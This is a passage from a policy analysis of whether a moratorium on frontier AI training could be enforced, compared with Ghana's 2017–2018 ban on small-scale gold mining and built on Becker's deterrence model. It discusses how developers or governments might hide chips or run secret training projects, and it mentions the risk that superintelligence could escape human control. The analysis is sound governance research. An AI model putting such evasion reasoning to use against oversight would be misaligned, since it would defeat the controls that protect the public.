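# Can a moratorium on frontier AI be enforced? Evidence from bans on small-scale gold mining

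## What an AI moratorium would forbid and why gold mining is a useful comparison

An AI moratorium is a temporary ban on developing artificial intelligence beyond some limit, with a stated or implied condition for lifting it. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In late 2026, these are the newest models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who favour a moratorium want time to learn how to control such systems before anyone builds much stronger ones. The usual objection is that frontier AI promises so much money and power that someone would keep developing it despite a ban, either in secret or in a country that had not joined the agreement.

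That is a claim about enforcement, and governments have long tried to stop other profitable activities, including small-scale gold mining. How far the experience with mining applies to AI depends a good deal on what a moratorium would physically have to stop.

### How a frontier model is made

Developers build frontier models using chips, mostly GPUs, which carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform almost a thousand trillion operations a second. Developers install thousands of such chips in a data centre, a building with the electricity, cooling and fast cabling they need to work as one machine.

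The training run comes next. The model starts as a huge set of meaningless numbers, called parameters or weights. Software gives it a piece of text with something missing, checks its prediction against the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. This repeats for weeks or months. Engineers call this long first run pre-training, and they follow it with shorter runs, called post-training, that train the model to follow instructions or write working code. Both stages shape the model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, without anyone programming that behaviour line by line.

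Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a unit of work rather than speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years. More compute has generally meant a more capable model, so most moratorium proposals count FLOP.

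A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model to answer questions or do work, which is called inference. Inference needs far less hardware than training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. He puts the weights of the top openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

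This gap explains why the proposals aim at training. To prevent a dangerous model, a government has to watch a limited number of very large machines. Once the model exists, it has to worry about every small cluster that could run a copy, and it can't prove to a rival that it has deleted all of its own copies. Barnett therefore argues that preventing the training run is far easier than containing the model afterward.

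### What the proposals would forbid

The most detailed treaty text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It relies mainly on compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Member states would prohibit every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Existing models could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

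The draft's ceiling on training compute is low enough to forbid training new models on the scale of some that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues use estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The draft would still let people use existing models of this size.

To enforce the ceiling, states would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory onward. Nobody could keep a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals. It would also slow down anyone who cheated, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed and four years at a more realistic half speed.

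The draft also restricts research, which seems to be the part Scher and colleagues like least, since they call such restrictions normally a bad idea. But better methods steadily lower the compute that a given capability requires, so a limit on compute alone would still let AI become more capable. States would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or would help people evade monitoring, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

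The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, with a technical body beneath it. Each could also gather its own intelligence on the other. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions, and, as a last resort, other efforts to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues compare these efforts to past interventions against violators of arms-control agreements. The draft sets conditions for ending the moratorium instead of a date. They suggest, among other conditions, a years-long track record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Building that record could take decades.

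The second proposal, Plan A, comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, and is explicitly not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A's terms change over time. *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of such agreements (Gan, 2026), dates the two governments' deal to 2029. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, every country first declares its computing hardware, and all new training runs stop worldwide for a time. The chips then go to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. From the early 2030s companies train stronger models again, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.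 They halt around 2035 with AI at the level of the best human experts, spend about five years on alignment with the help of those systems, and resume in 2040. To enforce a capability ceiling, officials would have to measure what a model can do, whereas under the MIRI draft they would mostly count the operations used to train it.

Plan A concedes part of the objection about secrecy. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, gives the group's estimate that the two powers could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The plan assumes that a rival hides the other 1.5% and uses them for the most dangerous project it can manage. The group calculates that such a project would take more than a decade to succeed, by which time the deal is supposed to have served its purpose. The plan is less clear about who would make decisions in the meantime. The critique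 *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* grants that the plan is detailed on making computing visible to governments, but objects that it contains no procedure for deciding anything.

The third text is much shorter and forbids nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is an open letter from July. By one count, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded a later count of 1,324. Signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. They say that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international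 coordination to pace automated research* points out, though news coverage sometimes groups it with calls for one.

None of this is law. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and a year later it is still missing on the American side. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected calls to slow down because he saw AI as a contest with China, while Congress remained divided and inactive. Meanwhile, the companies have pressed harder for limits. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits within hours of each other on 30 November. Anthropic's Amodei proposed legislation that includes a government power to block training. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass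 people, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

The US government has shown that it can restrict access to AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another after officials judged its capabilities similar. Those measures applied to models that the companies had already trained, whereas a moratorium would have to apply to the training itself.

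### Ban, moratorium, licence, formalization

People often call all of these proposals bans, but they differ in ways that matter for enforcement. Strictly speaking, a ban prohibits an activity indefinitely. A moratorium prohibits it until some condition is met. Licensing allows an activity only for those who hold a permit and follow its conditions. Formalization brings people who already work outside the law into a legal system of permits, taxes and standards.

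The MIRI draft is a moratorium above 10²⁴ FLOP and something close to licensing in the band below. Plan A starts as a moratorium, turns into licensing under a rising ceiling, and becomes a moratorium again in the mid-2030s. Formalization has no counterpart in AI yet, since there are no illegal frontier developers to legalize. It would become relevant if a moratorium failed for some years and governments had to decide what to do about the developers who had ignored it, as they regularly must with illegal gold miners.

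A company that expects a prohibition on training to end in five years also has a strong reason to keep its chips and staff together. Barnett notes that states might stockpile hardware if they see a prohibition coming.

### Three outcomes of enforcement

When a government enforces a ban, the activity may stop or its total amount may fall. Some of it may also reappear in another place, which is displacement, or continue in secret, in the same place or elsewhere, which is concealment. Real cases usually mix these outcomes, which can be hard to tell apart. After police clear miners from a valley, it looks empty whether the miners went home or crossed the ridge.

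How much good a ban does by shrinking an activity without ending it depends on the harm. If half the pits along a river close for good, the river carries roughly half the mud. But Scher and colleagues write that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", and on that view a moratorium that stops nineteen AI developers out of twenty has failed. Plan A focuses on how long development takes. If the twentieth developer has to work in hiding with a small fraction of the world's chips, he might need ten years to do what he could have done openly in one or two, and ten years may be enough. Even if the objection that AI development would continue in secret is true, judging a moratorium requires knowing how much would continue and how fast.

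### Why small-scale gold mining

Small-scale mining is labour-intensive mining by individuals or small groups, using anything from pans to excavators. It is also called artisanal mining, and in Ghana *galamsey*, a word now mostly used for the illegal kind. A typical crew digs gravel from a riverbed or a shallow pit and washes it so that the heavy gold settles out. Many crews then add mercury, which binds to the fine grains of gold, and burn off the mercury to leave the gold.

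Small-scale gold mining is a large industry made up of small operations. In Ghana, small-scale miners produced 2.1 million ounces of gold in 2018, or 43.1% of the country's output, and the sector employs 60% of the mining workforce, according to an article in The Conversation by a research scientist who studied twelve mining communities in the west of the country. The article also reports polluted water, degraded land, ruined fields, and mercury in soil and rivers. Governments ban small-scale mining mainly because of this damage, or they require a licence that many miners never obtain. In Ghana, getting one involves long waits and demanding requirements.

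Small-scale gold mining pays because gold is valuable. An ounce sold for roughly $1,270 on average in 2018, so Ghana's small-scale output that year was worth about $2.7 billion before anyone took a share. A person can start with a shovel and a pan, carry a month's earnings in a pocket, and sell to a buyer who cannot tell legal gold from illegal gold. The alternatives are often poor. An article in The Conversation lists poverty, unemployment and the involvement of political "big men" among the underlying causes. Ghana has tried a complete ban and military operations, but the number of miners has continued to rise.

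Writers on AI moratoria usually look to treaties as precedents. Scher and colleagues model their articles on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Al Ramiah and colleagues add the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Gan brings in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. This report adds gold mining, which is a useful test because the objection that a ban can't be enforced should be strongest there. Treaties primarily bind governments, while a mining ban has to work on a great many private people, each of whom makes money by breaking it.

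AI development shares some of the features that make a ban on mining hard to enforce. The profit is high, there are many actors, and restraint by one of them achieves little. A miner who walks away from a deposit leaves it for the next crew, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries under the same kind of pressure. The harm also falls largely on outsiders. Mercury from the mines reaches farmers downstream, while the miner and the gold buyer are both satisfied with the trade, so neither will report it to the police. An AI developer and its customers would be in much the same position if the model put third parties at risk.

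Frontier AI may be far less dispersed than gold, which is the main reason to doubt the comparison. Gold can lie under any of a thousand riverbanks, and a crew needs little equipment to mine it. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. If that is right, the failure of mining bans may be weak evidence about whether governments could stop a training run. The comparison is stronger once training is over, because a trained model can be a one-terabyte file that runs on a few GPUs. Such a file is about as easy to hide as gold and, unlike gold, can be copied.

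## Profit, penalties and the chance of being caught

People tend to break a ban when they gain more by breaking it than by obeying it. The economist Gary Becker built a model on this familiar idea in a 1968 essay, later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, people with ordinary motives can become offenders because they have more to gain or less to lose than others.

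A simple version of the model needs three quantities. Let π be the profit from a violation that nobody detects, over and above what the violator could have earned legally. Let p be the probability of detection, and S the penalty. If the authorities detect the violation, they confiscate the profit and impose the penalty as well. The violator therefore gains π with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p, and violation pays when

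(1 − p)π > pS.

Adding pπ to both sides gives π > p(π + S), so deterrence requires

p > π / (π + S).

The authorities have to catch more than half of all violators if the penalty equals the profit, but only a little over one in ten if the penalty is nine times the profit.

In Becker's own version, the offender keeps the gain and pays a fine out of it, which is equivalent if the fine equals π + S. His model also allows for different attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about the average result responds equally to a doubled fine and a doubled chance of conviction. Someone who dislikes risk responds more to the fine, and someone who enjoys risk responds more to the chance of conviction. Becker cites early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect.

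A government has to spend money on police and courts to raise the chance of catching offenders, but it can write a harsher penalty into law for almost nothing. Becker thinks this explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of capture. However, a harsher penalty deters only people who can be made to suffer it.

### A poor miner and a rich company

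Suppose a man can make $2,000 more from a season of illegal mining than from farming, and his pump and cash are worth $500 in total. Suppose an AI company could make $5 billion from a secret training run. The table applies the inequality to both, and to a man who owns an excavator and hires a crew. All the amounts are invented.

| Violator and penalty | Profit π | Penalty S | Detection must exceed |
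|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, fine as written in the law | $2,000 | $10,000 | 17% |
| Miner, fine he can actually pay | $2,000 | $500 | 80% |
| Miner, two years in prison | $2,000 | $6,500 | 24% |
| Excavator owner, machine seized | $30,000 | $90,000 | 25% |
| Company, small fine | $5 billion | $10 million | 99.8% |
| Company, very large fine | $5 billion | $95 billion | 5% |

A court can't collect more than a miner owns, so the police would have to catch four in five miners for the $10,000 fine to deter them. If miners could pay in full, catching about one in six would be enough. Raising the fine to $100,000 would make no difference to a miner who already can't pay $10,000.

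Prison gets around this problem, because even a man with no property has time to lose. Becker counts the cost of a sentence as the prisoner's lost earnings plus the value he puts on his freedom. The table assumes that the miner would have earned $3,000 from two years of farming, that he values his freedom at the same amount, and that the police also take his $500. Catching about one miner in four would then be enough. But the state has to pay for guards and food, and gets nothing back. A government can jail a few hundred miners as an example, but if it can't jail most of those it catches, the chance of prison stays low however many raids the police carry out. The chance is lower still for a miner who can bribe his way out.

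Seizure works best against the owner of the equipment. The excavator in the table is worth three times its owner's profit for the season, and he can't easily hide it. When the police burn it, his labourers lose a few days' wages and can look for work at the next pit.

The company can pay a large fine, so deterrence depends on whether the law sets one. A fine of $10 million would be negligible. A fine of $95 billion would deter the company even if inspectors caught only slightly more than one secret run in twenty, provided that it has the money and the government is willing to ruin it. Seizing the company's chips would hurt it about as much and would also stop the project. A court can also imprison the company's managers, and on Becker's definition prison costs a highly paid manager more than it costs a miner. The threat of prison matters because shareholders pay the fine, and the manager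 who approved the secret run may have already collected his bonus and left.

### Why a crackdown does not raise the price of gold

The discussion above treats profit as fixed, but enforcement can change it. *The Market for Illegal Goods* (Becker, Murphy and Grossman, 2006) shows, with drugs as its main example, that cracking down on sellers can increase the money flowing into an illegal trade.

The result depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. Becker and colleagues put it at about −0.5 for drugs. If enforcement makes drugs 10% more expensive to supply, sellers raise the price by 10%, customers buy about 5% less, and sellers' total revenue rises by about 5%. For small changes, the percentage change in revenue is (1 + e) times the percentage change in cost, where e is the elasticity. Revenue therefore rises with cost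 whenever e is between −1 and 0, the range economists call inelastic.

The extra revenue doesn't make the average seller richer, because it goes on hiding, lost goods and punishment, but the sellers who escape do get richer. Suppose a gram costs $10 to produce and conceal, the police catch one seller in five, and those caught lose the drug and pay a penalty of $20 a gram. Competition pushes the price to $17.50, which just compensates sellers for the risk, and a seller who escapes makes $7.50 a gram. If the government doubles the penalty, the price rises to $22.50 and the profit for a seller who escapes rises to $12.50. Fewer people buy the drug at the higher price, but the larger profit makes a successful sale look more tempting.

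Becker and colleagues argue that when demand is inelastic, a prohibition isn't worth enforcing, even if catching violators costs the government nothing, unless additional consumption harms outsiders more than it benefits the consumers. People who want an AI moratorium believe superintelligence meets this condition, so they can accept the argument and still want the ban.

The mechanism fails at its first step for gold from a single country, because a refinery can buy gold from anywhere, whereas a drug user usually has to buy from whoever supplies the city. In 2018 Ghana's small-scale miners produced less than 2% of the world's newly mined gold, and investors and central banks hold far larger stocks that they can sell. Hoffman (2026) reports in *Gold's 'disappointing year' prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast* that the Swiss bank UBS explains the price by interest rates, the strength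 of the dollar and demand from investors and central banks. If Ghana closes half its illegal pits, miners at the other half get the same price as before, so total revenue falls by half.

A gold ban is easier to enforce than a drug ban in one respect, because shutting down some miners doesn't raise the price the others get for their gold. Crews that keep mining may still gain a little from having less competition for good ground. But the world price can also rise for reasons unrelated to the ban, and the government can't prevent that.

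The price of gold has nearly tripled in dollar terms since 2017, when it averaged roughly $1,260 an ounce. It traded at $3,720 on 4 December 2026, according to Hoffman's *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz* (2026). This was after a November decline that was the worst monthly fall since 2016, according to an analyst cited in Christensen's *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (2026).

A miner's profit rises faster than the gold price, because his costs don't rise with it, at least not immediately. Suppose the miner in the table earned his $2,000 by selling 2.5 ounces for $3,150 at the 2017 price, with costs of $1,150, including the farm income he gave up. At today's price, the same gold sells for $9,300 and his profit is $8,150, about four times what it was. With the same prison sentence, the detection rate needed to deter him rises from 24% to 56%. In practice, some of the extra profit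 would go to landowners, fuel sellers and gold buyers, but that would give them more reason to keep the mining going.

The higher price also brings in more miners and makes poorer ground worth digging. If the police can make only a thousand arrests a year, doubling the number of miners halves each one's chance of arrest. So a high gold price raises the detection rate needed to deter mining while lowering the actual rate. A penalty that deterred miners in 2017 might not deter them in 2026, even if the police worked just as hard.

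### What AI developers earn and owe

The revenues in AI are much larger and have grown much faster. Anthropic has had to publish its accounts because it listed its shares in November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

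At this rate of growth, fixed penalties soon deter less. A $5 billion fine would have equaled nearly eleven months of Anthropic's revenue at the level of late 2025, but less than four weeks at the level of late 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in one year, while the gold price took nine years to triple. A legislator who wanted to deter AI companies would have to tie the penalty to their revenue or assets.

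The profit from violating a moratorium (π) is only what a secret, stronger model would add, not a company's total revenue, because both the MIRI draft and Plan A let companies keep selling existing models. The present figures are more useful as a guide to what a company could lose. Nolan gives Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September as $146.6 billion, including an available credit line, and its share sale then raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

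A penalty of $200 billion would take most of that. With a 10% chance of detection, it would deter any secret project worth less than about $22 billion to the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that investors briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. If its managers thought a secret lead would eventually add a quarter to that value, or $500 billion, the same penalty would deter them only with a detection chance above 71%.

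The company's commitments are larger still. A filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic can meet these obligations only if it keeps growing. It could grow for some time by using the chips to sell its existing models to more customers. But if a moratorium stopped the growth, the company might end up in roughly the position of the poor miner. A company near bankruptcy has little left to lose from a fine, and its owners may prefer a small chance of recovery to a certain loss.

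I would expect that pressure to show up first as lobbying for exemptions, which is legal and cheap.

 

A worldwide moratorium could raise the price of AI, an effect that is missing from Ghanaian gold. If one country stopped training alone, its customers could turn to foreign models, much as a refinery turns to another country's gold. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted the cloud analyst David Linthicum, who expected foreign customers to drift away like this in response to a US government order against Anthropic. Under a worldwide moratorium, customers could not get stronger models abroad, so demand for them would build up and people would pay more for whatever they could get. Much of that money would go to companies with legal models, since nobody could legally undercut them with a better one. Those companies would then have good reason to report anyone who broke the moratorium.

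### What a secret lead would be worth

A moratorium raises the value of being ahead in one way and lowers it in another. In an open race, competitors soon catch up. Competitors who obey a moratorium stop advancing, so a developer who cheats could stay ahead for years. But he can't advertise the model or sell access to it, and the $17 billion a quarter comes from open sales.

If an open lead lasts six months and a secret one lasts five years, the secret lead is worth more as long as the developer can earn over a tenth of the model's commercial value while keeping the model secret. Illegal gold may sell for nearly its full price, well above that threshold. A secret model is harder to pass off as legal. A company could still use it internally to write software, or train a smaller, legal model on its answers and credit the improvement to clever engineering. But under the MIRI draft, which also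 restricts research, such a sudden improvement would itself look suspicious.

A miner can sell his gold the week he digs it up, while a hidden AI project might need years to produce anything valuable. If inspectors have an independent 20% chance of finding the project each year, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years and an 89% chance within ten. The true figures would be lower if the projects that survive the first year tend to be the better hidden ones. Even so, slowing a secret project helps deter it by giving inspectors more time to find it.

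A moratorium probably lowers the value of a secret lead for a company that depends on sales to the public. The main exception is AI that can speed up its own development, since a company might then turn a small hidden lead into a decisive one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to achieve this kind of self-improvement and a warning that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. This fits a June report in Fortune that the company would support a pause only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped on the same terms. A company with this outlook might obey a moratorium it trusted, but break it if it thought its rivals were doing so.

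### Governments and researchers

A government doesn't need customers and could use a secret model for intelligence, weapons research or hacking, where secrecy is an advantage. It might therefore capture most of the value that a company would have to give up to keep its model secret. No court would punish it, but other governments could respond with sanctions, a cut-off of chips or sabotage, and its rivals would probably resume their own training. The rivals' training would hurt it only if they could catch up in time, which depends on how soon they found out. A government can also protect a domestic company from inspectors, in which case the threat of fines would hardly deter the company.

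The danger of the project itself may restrain a government. If its leaders believe that superintelligence could escape their control, they should count that risk against the project even if nobody ever detects them. Leaders who dismiss the danger will expect a much larger profit. Since Scher and colleagues think that even one breakout would be too many, the penalty has to deter the most confident government, not just the average one.

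Individual researchers are probably the easiest to deter. In Becker's model, the profit from crime is compared with the best legal alternative, and a skilled AI researcher can earn a very good living legally. A secret project could offer more money, but the researcher couldn't publish the work or put it on a CV, and would risk prison and the end of a career. A miner's alternative is often a poor farm or no job at all. This difference makes an AI moratorium easier to enforce, because a company would have to persuade many such researchers to join a large secret project. It helps much less if the employer is a government that can promise them immunity or punish them for refusing.

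## Ghana's ban on small-scale mining and the crackdowns that followed

In April 2017 Ghana's government told all small-scale miners to stop work, including those with a licence. It sent soldiers to the goldfields that August and kept the ban in place until December 2018. The ban covered the whole activity at once, as an AI moratorium would, and figures for gold sales and river pollution are available from before, during and after it.

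### How the ban came about

Ghana had already tried force in May 2013, when President John Mahama set up a task force that worked with the army and police to arrest illegal miners. Hilson and Maconachie (2020), in *For the Environment*, recount that Mahama softened his stance after allegations that soldiers and police had abused miners, looted gold and wrecked equipment. National television showed footage of this conduct. His government also seemed to realise that it could not keep using soldiers against work that employed at least a million people. The task force was dormant for the last two years of his presidency.

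His rival, Nana Akufo-Addo, campaigned in the mining town of Obuasi in July 2016 and promised to legalize galamsey. He won the election that December. Within months of taking office, he revived Mahama's task force and declared that he would put his presidency on the line over illegal mining.

Much of the pressure on him came from the capital, Accra, where staff at the radio station Citi FM ran a campaign called #StopGalamseyNow. They published pictures of ruined land and polluted rivers and collected signatures for a petition to parliament. According to Tei-Kumadoe, in *Ban on artisanal and small-scale mining*, the campaign also drew on the state water company's struggle to supply parts of the country from polluted rivers. The public was sympathetic, according to survey results in *Ghanaians disapprove of illegal mining, endorse alternative livelihood support by government* (Armah-Attoh,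 2017).

Published accounts date the start of the ban to January, February, March or April 2017, but April best fits the news reports of the time. On 30 March, the Minerals Commission, which regulates mining, was still only considering a freeze on new licences, according to Citi FM's *Small-scale mining licenses to be suspended over galamsey* (2017). The lands minister, John Peter Amewu, announced that freeze on 4 April, as GhanaWeb's *Government suspends licenses for small scale miners* (2017) reported the next day. A six-month freeze on all small-scale mining was in force by 19 May, according to Citi FM's *Flout ban on mining at your risk* (2017), and Starr FM's *Small scale miners demonstrate in Kumasi* (2017) later dated its start to April. The January date, which appears in several later accounts, can't be right and may come from confusion with the month Akufo-Addo took office.

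Tony Aubynn, the head of the Minerals Commission, had told Citi FM that a halt to all mining was "not a bad idea", but that the government couldn't punish people who followed the law for other people's lawbreaking. The government banned licensed miners from working anyway. Amewu later argued that most of the licences were not genuine, and said in GhanaWeb's *Government to extend ban on small scale mining* that officials had issued 68–70% of them in December, apparently the month of the election. The legal basis for the ban looks weak. A commentary in Graphic Online found no provision that lets a minister ban lawful mining because other people mine illegally.

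### Excavators by the roadside

Amewu first gave illegal miners 21 days to leave their sites. By the deadline, around 20 April, owners had voluntarily removed 544 excavators, according to Aubynn's count in MyJoyOnline (2017). No soldiers had arrived yet. This is roughly what Becker's model would predict for owners who stood to lose expensive machines.

When Amewu toured sites in the Western Region on 23 April, he found excavators parked along the roads. Kasapa FM (2017) reported that he suspected the owners were waiting for the pressure to ease so they could go back, and that he gave them another 30 days to remove the machines. An AI company could wait out a moratorium in the same way, though under the MIRI draft its chips would at least be in monitored facilities, whereas Ghana left the excavators with their owners.

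### Operation Vanguard and the extensions

The main enforcement effort, Operation Vanguard, began on 1 August 2017, about four months after the ban. The government sent 400 men from the army, air force, navy and police, with tanks and other military vehicles, to the Ashanti, Western and Eastern regions. Soon afterwards, a clash in Obuasi killed one miner, according to Knott's (2017) report for the news agency AFP, in *All that glitters*.

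Four hundred men were very few for the job. A research analyst whom Knott interviewed put the number of people in illegal mining at about a million, or 2,500 for each member of the force. Oxford Business Group's *Ghana lifts ban on small-scale mining* reports hundreds of arrests during the operation. Even a thousand arrests would have meant catching only one miner in a thousand. The invented miner in the previous section would have given up only if he faced about a one-in-four chance of prison. Soldiers could scare off or dispossess many people they didn't arrest, so the arrest rate understates the pressure on miners, but it is still far below one in four.

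The miners also had few other ways to earn a living. The same analyst estimated that they typically earned $100 to $300 a month, while a farmer could expect about $70. In July 2017, 22 men became trapped in an illegal mine, and rescuers gave up after five days. Andrew Anchaba, whose cousin was among the dead, told AFP that he was still mining. He said the government had promised jobs, but none had appeared.

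The moratorium was supposed to end in October 2017. By then Amewu considered an extension inevitable because the ban had not achieved enough of its aims, according to Citi FM's *Ban on small-scale mining will be extended* (2017). He extended it by three months, to January 2018, and then extended it again. By May 2018 the extension had become indefinite. Before the ban could be lifted, officials now had to finish an audit of the sector and the cabinet had to approve (University of Cape Town, 2018).

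Licensed miners opposed the ban throughout. GhanaWeb's *Small scale miners disagree with Lands Minister over moratorium* (2017) describes a meeting in May at which they confronted Amewu in red armbands and black mourning cloth. They said they supported action against destructive miners but still had to repay their business loans. They demonstrated in Kumasi in September. Starr FM's *Small scale Miners vow to defy ban and resume work* (2018) reports that a group of them announced in August 2018 that it would defy the ban.

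The government lifted the moratorium on 17 December 2018, but only for miners it had vetted and licensed under stricter rules. Everyone else was still mining illegally.

### The gold that miners sold during the ban

In 2017 the deputy lands minister, Barbara Oteng-Gyasi, told Reuters that she expected "at least a 50 percent drop" in small-scale production, according to GhanaWeb's *Gold diamond output to drop as government curbs small scale mining* (2017).

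The recorded drop was much smaller, and it didn't last. Modern Ghana's *Small-Scale Gold Production Dropped By Only 6% In 2017 Despite Ban* cites Minerals Commission figures showing that small-scale output fell 16%, from 1,654,919 ounces in 2016 to 1,393,395 in 2017. The 6% in the headline is the 6-point fall in small-scale miners' share of national output, from 39% to 33%. *Ghana's War On Illegal Mining Has Failed*, by the political scientists Gordon Crawford and Gabriel Botchwey in allAfrica, gives a somewhat higher figure for 2017, almost 1.5 million ounces, and almost 2 million for 2018. The 2018 figure was a record, even though small-scale mining was illegal until the middle of December that year. The article in The Conversation puts 2018 output at 2.1 million ounces.

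The table shows these figures alongside the turbidity, or cloudiness, of two rivers, measured in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). Drinkers may object to water above 5 NTU. The river data come from *Impact of the ban on illegal mining activities on raw water quality* (Bawa, Antwi-Agyei and Domfeh, 2022), which studies a water treatment plant at Konongo in the Ashanti Region and also cites official readings from larger rivers. The output figures for 2014 and 2015 are from Hilson and Maconachie.

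| Year | Recorded small-scale output, million ounces | Konongo plant, yearly average, NTU | Pra River, single readings, NTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.49 | 36 | – |
| 2015 | 1.03 | 35 | – |
| 2016 | 1.65 | 81 | 1,824 (February), 3,822 (July) |
| 2017 | 1.39 to 1.5 | 35 | – |
| 2018 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 15 | 2,061 (February), 109 (July) |
| 2019 | – | 22 | 104 (February), 184 (July) |
| 2020 | – | – | 1,519 (February) |

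The 2017 figure includes about three months when mining was still legal. If miners produced at the 2016 rate until the end of March, their recorded output over the next nine months was about 21% below that rate. This is still less than half the fall Oteng-Gyasi had predicted.

But recorded output counts only the gold that reaches official buyers, not all the gold that miners dig up. For decades the state's gold-buying company bought from both licensed and unlicensed miners. By 2008 Ghana had only about 100 licensed small-scale operations but between 200,000 and 500,000 small-scale miners, so most of the recorded gold must have been illegal. Smugglers took the rest of the illegal gold out of the country, and nobody has a reliable figure for it. The government claimed that they took out $7 billion worth in 2016, which Hilson and Maconachie think is probably an exaggeration. At the 2017 price,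 that would have been about 5.6 million ounces, more than the country's entire recorded output.

Recorded output can therefore change a lot while the amount of mining stays the same. It fell by 31% between 2014 and 2015, when there was no ban. Officials told Hilson and Maconachie that the fall was due to Chinese buyers diverting gold from the state. Output then rose by 61% in a year. Given these swings, a 16% fall in 2017 doesn't prove that the ban reduced mining.

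The 2018 record doesn't prove that mining increased, either, because the recorded figure can also rise when less gold is smuggled. As an invented example, suppose miners dug up 3 million ounces in 2016 and smugglers took 45% of it, leaving 1.65 million for official buyers. If miners dug up 2.4 million in 2018 and smugglers took 17%, official buyers would get about 2 million. Mining would have fallen by a fifth while the recorded figure rose by a fifth. A drop in smuggling is plausible because the crackdown also targeted foreigners in the gold trade. Hilson and Maconachie argue that regaining control of gold buying may have been one of the government's real aims.

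Unless much of the gold came from old stocks or neighbouring countries, the figure means that small-scale miners produced at least about 2 million ounces in 2018 in defiance of the ban. A government enforcing an AI moratorium wouldn't have even this check, because a developer can profit from a secret model without selling it.

### What happened to the rivers

Mining in or beside a river stirs up silt, so the water should clear if miners stop. It did clear at Konongo, which draws its water from the Anuru River. Bawa and colleagues analysed 168 turbidity readings from 2006 to 2019, the equivalent of one a month. Turbidity averaged 47 NTU up to 2016 and 24 NTU from 2017 on, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

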